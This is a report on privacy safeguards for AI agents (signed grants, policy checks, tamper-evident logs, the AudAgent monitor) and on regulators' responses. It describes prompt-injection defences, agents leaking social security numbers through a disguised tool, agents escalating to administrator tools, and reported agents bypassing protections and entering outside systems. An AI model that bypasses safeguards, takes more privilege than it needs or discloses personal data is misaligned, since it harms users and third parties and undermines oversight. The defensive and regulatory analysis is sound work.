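The controller's duty of accountability requires evidence of who told an agent to act, particularly when one agent passes work to another. A record that "the travel agent" bought a ticket does not provide this. The AEPD recommends giving agents cryptographic identities and credentials that expire quickly, and preventing them from transferring permissions to each other except in flows the organisation has defined in advance.

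Digital signatures can make such a record verifiable. The holder of a secret key signs a statement, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. For the Lyon trip, this could work as follows:

1. The employer's system signs a grant stating that this employee authorises this agent to book a trip to Lyon, for up to €400, until 10 March.
2. The travel agent attaches the grant to each tool call and signs the call with its own key.
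3. If it asks a second agent to search for hotels, it issues a narrower grant that covers only searches by city and date and lasts one hour.
4. The service receiving the call checks all the signatures and confirms that no grant is broader than the one before it.

In a dispute over an unwanted purchase, these records could prove that a €400 ticket was within the employee's grant, but not that she wanted to fly on the 21st. They would also identify her to every service that checks them. To avoid this, the employer can replace her name with a temporary identifier that only the employer can trace.

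### One policy check and two tool calls

A single program can combine several of these controls by examining every tool call before it leaves:

```
Allow the call only if:
    the user's grant has a valid signature and has not expired
    and the agent making the call is the agent named in the grant
    and the grant covers this tool
    and, for every type of data in the call,
        the policy lets this recipient have it for the grant's purpose
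Otherwise: block the call or ask the user
```

The program takes the purpose from the signed grant because a model under an outsider's influence could state any purpose. Suppose the policy for booking the Lyon trip lets ten named booking sites receive the city, the dates and the number of guests. The agent makes two searches:

| Check | Lyon, two nights from 12 March, one guest | The same search, with "wheelchair user" added |
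|---|---|---|
| Agent | The travel agent named in the grant | The same |
| User grant | Valid until 10 March; covers hotel searches | The same |
| Purpose | Booking the Lyon trip | The same |
| Data type | City, dates, number of guests: permitted | Also health data: not permitted |
| Recipient | A booking site on the list | The same |
| Result | The program sends the search | The program blocks the search |

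The agent can still find a suitable room. It can search without the health information, use the employer's own machines to pick out accessible rooms from the results, and then ask the employee whether it may tell the chosen hotel about her disability. If she agrees, one company learns about it instead of five.

The check depends on correct labels. An accessibility field has a fixed meaning, but the model might write "near a dialysis centre, please" in a comments box, and the program would have to classify that text as health data.

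*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, tests a stricter system. One model writes the plan as a short program, using only the user's request. A second model, which has no tools, reads the outside material. Other software tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a policy before every tool call. The system completed 77% of tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That is a modest loss in exchange for preventing an outsider's text from rewriting the plan. However, somebody still has to write the policies, and the design works poorly for tasks where the next step depends on what an email says.

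### Tamper-evident logs

A controller must be able to demonstrate compliance and must document its breaches, so it needs records. The AEPD wants logs of the information an agent processes, the sources it consults and the services it uses. The ICO says that understanding an agent's reasoning may take "an intensive investigation of logs and error conditions". A log is weak evidence if the company under investigation can change it without being detected.

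A common remedy is a hash chain. A hash function H turns any text into a short code that changes if the text changes. The log stores a code with each entry, calculated from the entry and the previous code:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If someone alters entry 40, its code no longer matches, and neither do the codes that follow. The company could recalculate the whole chain to hide the change, so it should regularly deposit the latest code with an outsider. Even then, the chain only shows that nobody changed the entries afterwards, not that they were true or that the agent recorded everything.

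Logs are themselves personal data. A full record of the travel agent's work would reveal where the employee has been, which clients she met and what she asked for. The AEPD warns that such records can become profiles of employees, and that attackers may target them. It recommends recording only what traceability and security require, using pseudonyms and setting expiry dates. These limits are in tension with the AEPD's own demand for detailed records. One compromise is to log the type of data instead of the data itself, such as "health data, booking site 3, blocked".

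Deletion is also a problem because removing an entry breaks the chain. A developer can avoid this by encrypting personal details, storing them outside the chain, and putting only a hash of the encrypted text in the chain. Destroying the encryption key then makes the details unreadable and leaves the chain intact.

### Comparing an agent with its privacy policy

A log records what an agent did, but someone still has to compare this with what its supplier promised. Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025), in *AudAgent*, describe a program that makes the comparison while the agent is running. It serves transparency and accountability, and works in four stages:

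1. Four language models separately turn the supplier's privacy policy into rules. Each rule covers a type of data, how the supplier collects it, why it uses it, who else may receive it and how long it keeps it. The program retains only the types of data that at least three models have found.
2. It monitors the traffic between the user's computer, the language model and the tools. Presidio, a detection tool from Microsoft, labels the personal data.
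3. It matches general terms in the policy with specific data, so that a rule on location information also covers an IP address.
4. It follows each item through collection, use and disclosure, with a timer for retention. It raises an alert if a step breaks a rule or if the policy does not mention that type of data, and it can also block the action.

For example, a policy might let an agent share an email address with Google Workspace and keep it for 30 days. Sending the address to Google Workspace on day 5 would pass, but sending it to a search engine or using it on day 31 would not.

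In one demonstration, a user asked an agent to find more contact details for a friend, Bob. The supplier's policy allowed the agent to process Bob's data, but the user had added a rule against giving personal email addresses to outside tools, so AudAgent flagged a web search that contained Bob's email address. Bob was not a user himself, so he depended on his friend to add that rule.

Zheng and colleagues also gave social security numbers to agents based on four companies' models. All four agents refused to enter a number into a web search. When the researchers disguised the search tool as one for saving files, only the agent using GPT-4o still refused. The DeepSeek agent warned the user and asked for confirmation, while the Claude and Gemini agents went ahead. AudAgent has a built-in rule that blocks any such transmission, but the rule would also stop a payroll agent from doing legitimate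 work. The test used only two requests and models from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers counted refusing to save a user's own number to a file as stronger protection.

The program's detector is its main weakness. On 100 test prompts, it found 75% of the personal data, and 86% of its detections were correct. On 100 samples from a harder collection, it found 52%, and 64% of its detections were correct. A company that relied on it to block leaks would miss between a quarter and a half of the personal data in material like this. Speed is less of a problem. After a start-up time of about 3.7 seconds, the program added 0.12 to 0.51 seconds to tasks that took two to four seconds.

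The translation of policies into rules is also less certain than the researchers calculate. They say that if each of the four models is right 80% of the time, agreement among three raises confidence above 94%. This assumes that the models make mistakes independently, but they may well misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. The program also reduces every purpose to "relevant" or "irrelevant", which is too crude to test purpose limitation. An agent can also follow its supplier's policy and still break the law if the policy allows too much.

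### Training the model

Developers can also train a model to avoid using more powerful tools than it needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) examines agents that choose a more powerful tool than the task requires. For instance, if a calendar tool times out, an agent might switch to an administrator's tool that can read everyone's calendar. The researchers tried a prompt that told agents to prefer the least powerful tool, avoid elevated permissions and retry before escalating. They also developed a training method that starts with examples of good behaviour and then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on practice tasks. The training aims to make the model escalate only as a last resort, rather than after a temporary error.

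Lan, Inan and colleagues used a similar approach to disclosure in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They used about 700 invented examples to train models to consider which details are appropriate to share with a given recipient. The models then disclosed less without performing worse on their tasks, and the improvement carried over to the PrivacyLens test.

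Training can help in situations that no policy writer foresaw, such as the comments box in the hotel search, but it offers no guarantee. Prompts are weaker than training. In the experiment by Biéchy and colleagues, an instruction to prefer the least intrusive source had almost no effect on its own. Developers therefore have good reason to combine training with a program that enforces firm limits.

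The evidence on all these methods is still limited. Mireshghallah and Li include local data minimisation and privacy-focused training among the measures that work today. But fewer than 8% of the 1,322 AI privacy papers they reviewed, dating from 2016 to 2025, covered leaks by agents or the ways models infer and combine personal details.

### What the ICO asked for

On 8 October 2026, the ICO asked developers, deployers and other experts for evidence on how they handle these problems. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that the 37-page document is not binding, but the answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will consider in enforcement. The ICO's Richard Nevinson said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance", according to Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers,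 turns to AI agents*.

The call contains 30 requests under six themes. The table lists the most specific request in each theme, as identified by Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, with an assessment of whether current tools could meet it:

| Theme | Requests | Most specific request | Can current tools meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data security | 5 | Tamper-evident logs that record the agent's identity with its actions | Largely, with signatures and hash chains |
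| Transparency | 8 | Summaries and audit trails showing what an agent did and with whose data | Partly; detectors miss many personal details in free text |
| Accountability | 5 | What developers should tell deployers so that they can set out controller and processor roles | No; this needs documentation and contracts |
| Automated decisions | 5 | How logging supports lawful decisions with several stages | Partly; logs show the steps but not whether a reviewer thought about them |
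| Fairness and purpose limitation | 3 | Real examples of assessing whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one | No; software can enforce the answer but not supply it |
| Lawful processing | 4 | How companies assess legitimate interests when training models that coordinate agents | No; this is a legal judgement |

The tools therefore work best for security. Besides logs, the ICO asked about keeping users' sessions separate, which developers can largely achieve by dividing memory and using separate credentials. Transparency is the subject of the most requests, and these are harder to meet. Software can summarise each task from the log, which is safer than asking the model to recall what it did. But to list everyone whose data the agent used, the software would have to recognise each client and colleague mentioned in an email.

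The three themes that tools cannot settle account for 12 of the 30 requests. The ICO accepts that technical measures are only part of the answer, alongside governance and organisational changes. Some technical measures are also beyond a single developer's control. For example, an agent can present a signed grant to a hotel's website, but the signature gives no protection unless the hotel checks it.

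## What have regulators done so far?

Regulators have dealt with agents mainly through guidance, questions and voluntary commitments. Their best-known orders and fines over LLM software concern chatbots, and a court has annulled the most prominent fine.

| Method | What it obliges a company to do | Has it reached agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Nothing new, as it explains existing duties | Yes, in Spain and the UK |
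| Enquiries | Answer questions, which a regulator can usually make compulsory | Yes, in the UK |
| Voluntary commitments | Nothing a court would enforce directly, though breaking one invites an investigation | Yes, in the UK and Ireland |
| Orders | Stop or change the processing, unless a court lifts the order | Not in the cases below |
| Fines | Pay, unless a court annuls the fine | Not in the cases below |

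### Guidance

In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, has advised businesses that use agents. According to SCL's *When AI Acts*, a legal commentary, the CMA tells businesses to disclose that a customer is dealing with AI if this might affect the customer's decisions, and not to exaggerate what an agent can do. It also tells them to consider compliance when they design, train and prompt the agent. The advice is not binding, but the CMA can fine businesses that break consumer law up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court. A British airline whose chatbot invented a refund rule could therefore face action from the CMA as well as a claim from the passenger.

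The ICO has moved more slowly. It said explicitly that its January paper on agents was not guidance. That month, two ministers asked it for a plan to enable safe AI-powered innovation, building on its earlier commitments to support economic growth. The request shows that the government wants the ICO to encourage the industry as well as regulate it. The ICO (2026) responded in May by listing a code of practice on AI among its priorities for the following year.

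### The ICO and the model developers

Most agents depend on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that companies can adapt to many uses. A change by one model developer can therefore affect thousands of products. The ICO's interest in these developers began with a 2024 consultation, which drew more than 200 responses. *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people* (Almond, 2024) reported that the regulator had found a serious lack of transparency, especially about training data.

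In 2025, the ICO set up a programme to supervise the developers directly. It chose 11 companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, share of the UK market and use of higher-risk training data, as Stan reports. By 8 October 2026, ten of them had changed their practices or promised to: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The ICO paused its supervision of the eleventh, xAI, when it opened a formal investigation.

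The ICO expects developers that train models on personal data to identify a lawful basis, be transparent, let people exercise their rights, and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*). These duties already existed in law, so the major AI firms that pledged changes have largely promised to comply with existing requirements.

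The published examples are modest improvements to companies' documents. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* reports that Anthropic has updated its privacy policy for non-users to explain why it processes personal data at each stage of developing a model. Apple has said it will add details of its purposes, safety measures and filters to its privacy documents and its assessment of legitimate interests. The promised improvements to how people exercise their rights could matter more, provided they let non-users find out what data a company holds about them.

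### A problem the ICO cannot solve alone

The ICO also acknowledges that current training practices make it technically difficult to comply with data protection law. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) reports that the ICO has raised these "boundaries of the law" with the government, because it thinks a solution will need industry, regulators and ministers to work together.

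This admission is striking because the ICO is also accepting commitments from the same companies. If a standard training method cannot fully comply with the law, better privacy notices will not fix the problem. Either the method or the law has to change, and until then the ICO has to decide how strictly to enforce the rules.

Jameson explains in *Mind the gap* that none of the Article 9 exceptions for special category data fits model development neatly, yet text collected on a large scale is likely to include some of this data. In its draft guidelines on web scraping, the EDPB suggests that incidental collection may fall outside the strict prohibition if the processing resembles a search engine's and the developer did not intend to collect such data, could not easily have known beforehand that it would, and takes steps to prevent the data from spreading.

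A company that supplies an agent could hardly use this argument to justify training on customers' mailboxes. It would know in advance that private mail contains information about people's illnesses, and reading one customer's correspondence is not much like indexing the public web.

The law may change. *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data‑intensive technologies* (2026), a UK Government call for evidence that closed in September, asked whether the rules need more guidance, targeted changes or fundamental reform. Ministers wrote that agents "highlight tensions with our existing data regulation". They also asked how companies use consent as a basis for agents' processing, how they define and record an agent's delegated authority, and whether the roles of controller and processor will remain suitable. Companies therefore have some reason to wait before making expensive changes, which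 weakens the ICO's position in negotiations.

### Enquiries about agents

On the day it announced the developers' commitments, the ICO opened its call for evidence on agents and confirmed that it had contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, about recent tests and deployments. According to DIGIT, some agents had reportedly bypassed protections, communicated through unauthorised channels and entered outside systems. The ICO said this raised potential concerns about safeguards, accountability and oversight. It announced no findings against the four organisations.

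Safety tests can concern a privacy regulator even when testers fill a simulated office with invented people, because an agent that leaves the simulation and reaches a real system may process real people's data. Somebody has to be the controller for that processing, and the organisation running the test is the obvious candidate. It could argue that it never decided to process those people's data, but the ICO is unlikely to accept that.

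The ICO also intervened before the UK launch of Muse, a consumer product from Meta. In its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), published on 24 November, the ICO said it had explained Meta's legal responsibilities to the company and stressed that both users and the wider public must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme that lets the ICO examine the technology, the user experience and feedback as the product develops.

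This is probably the closest supervision of an agent described here. An agent's risks depend partly on how people use it, so continued monitoring makes more sense than a single check before release. But the ICO's statement does not specify what Meta must report, how often, or what would happen if the reports revealed a problem. The ICO also says that Meta remains responsible for complying with the law, so the statement is not an approval of Muse.

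### Supervision in Ireland

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has worked in this way for longer. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes how it supervised AI products from 2021 to 2025. This supervision is voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. Companies discuss a planned product with the regulator before they begin processing data, so that it can identify serious risks and influence the design. The Commission reports that this work has increased significantly, partly because of generative AI. Its observations cover transparency, legal bases, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, which are much the same problems that agents raise.

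These talks can delay a product. In June 2023, Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard after the Irish regulator said it had not received enough information about privacy, including an impact assessment. Google launched Bard there a month later with more explanation and more controls for users. In June 2024, Meta paused its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts. It started almost a year later, after changing its notices and objection form.

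Talks with companies are not always enough. In August 2024, the Irish regulator asked the High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot Grok. X agreed to suspend the practice within days, and the following month it made that commitment permanent for the posts in dispute. The regulator still opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025. In December 2026, the regulator turned to agents and got several companies to promise not to train on private messages.

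### Italy's case against OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used its formal powers much earlier. In March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and, in some cases, payment details. At the end of that month, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It cited the lack of a legal basis for training, poor information about how people's data was used, and the absence of age checks. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding clearer notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age check.

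In December 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for similar reasons and for failing to notify it of the March 2023 breach. It also ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times the company's revenue in Italy during the relevant period. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

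The annulment removed what had been Europe's most prominent penalty for training a language model, though another court could rule differently on another company's conduct. The Garante has also acted against other chatbots. In January 2025, it ordered a block on DeepSeek's processing of Italians' data. A few months later, it fined Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million over its legal basis, privacy notice and age checks. None of these cases concerned software that carries out tasks with tools.

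### The investigations of Grok

The UK's investigation of xAI and X could produce the next important decision. The ICO (2026) opened it in February, after reports that people had used Grok to generate sexualised images of others without their consent. It is examining the companies' legal bases, design choices and safeguards, and how Grok used personal data to produce such images. When it announced the investigation, the ICO had reached no view on whether the companies had broken the law, and the investigation was still under way in October. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Macfarlanes' commentary *X marks the spot*.

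A decision about the images could also matter for agents that do tasks such as booking hotels, because it might establish how far a developer is responsible when a user's instruction causes a model to misuse a third person's data. People whose data is in an agent user's mailbox are in much the same position as that third person.

### The United States

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and xAI, to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked, among other things, how they use and share personal information from conversations. The FTC was using its power to conduct studies, so it did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. In August 2025, the Texas attorney general began investigating Meta and Character.AI over chatbots marketed for mental health. One of his concerns was that the companies promised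 confidentiality but used conversations for advertising and product development.

The nearest precedent for a personal assistant involves Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, which predates LLM-based agents. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle federal allegations that Alexa kept children's recordings for too long and that the company did not fully honour parents' requests to delete them. Amazon denied breaking the law. The settlement required it to delete certain data and barred it from using that data to improve its products. An agent supplier that told customers it had erased a memory, but kept a copy for training, could face a similar claim.

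### Powers under the EU AI Act

European regulators also gained powers outside privacy law on 2 August 2026, when the European Commission's AI Office could begin enforcing the AI Act's duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. The office can demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures, so it can examine the model inside an agent. The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

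Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, doubts that access alone will be enough. She argues that providers' own criteria still partly define compliance, and that providers don't have to disclose choices such as when to stop testing. She proposes a public classification of these choices, which would make them visible without telling providers how to decide.

Her argument is about safety, but it applies equally to privacy. A supplier that tested only obvious secrets, such as card numbers, might report that its agent "rarely" shares unnecessary data. A regulator that asked only for the result would miss the more common leaks of bookings and preferences.

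### Negotiation or penalties?

Supervision has a clear advantage where a mistake would be hard to reverse. A regulator cannot recover a million private emails once a company has trained a model on them, and a fine three years later would not help the people who wrote them. Negotiation can also address designs that are risky but not clearly illegal, which describes much of what agents do. A company may be more willing to disclose problems if it does not expect every admission to be used as evidence against it.

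Critics of the ICO think it relies too much on this approach. In November 2025, more than 70 organisations, academics and lawyers, including the Open Rights Group, asked a parliamentary committee to investigate what they saw as a collapse in the ICO's enforcement. Their immediate complaint was the ICO's decision not to investigate a government data leak that had endangered Afghans, but the objection is broader. A private agreement sets no precedent, gives a victim no finding to rely on in court and gives competitors little guidance on where the limits are. Outsiders also cannot judge whether the regulator asked for enough.

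Besides quick talks and slow fines, regulators can issue fast public orders. Italy's 2023 order led to changes in ChatGPT in about a month, as fast as the talks over Bard, and other companies could read the reasons for it. An order aimed at one dangerous feature, such as training on private messages, could be as quick as negotiation and as clear as a formal decision. But the regulator may act on incomplete evidence, and a court may overturn the order after the company has lost customers.

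Formal powers can also make negotiation work better. In October 2023, the ICO issued Snap with a preliminary enforcement notice over My AI, a chatbot in Snapchat, because it thought Snap might not have assessed the risks properly. Snap carried out a more thorough assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024 without a penalty. X's rapid undertaking in Ireland also came after the regulator had gone to court. Poireault reports that the ICO has promised to intervene where companies expose people to avoidable harm or lack adequate safeguards, but companies will take that promise less seriously if the ICO never intervenes.

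Negotiation is a reasonable way to start regulating agents, since regulators are still working out how the law applies. It is harder to defend once a product has millions of users and the same fault keeps recurring. The ICO's change of leadership also matters, because promises that exist mainly in correspondence depend on officials who remember why they asked for them. Stephenson Harwood's *The ICO at a turning point* explains that a board will replace the single commissioner, and that the chief executive has been covering the commissioner's duties since John Edwards resigned in June 2026.

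Regulators could address much of the criticism by publishing the commitments and their deadlines, with trade secrets removed. For Muse, the ICO could disclose what Meta has to report and which results would trigger a formal investigation. Users, and the people who write to them, could then judge whether Meta had kept its commitments.
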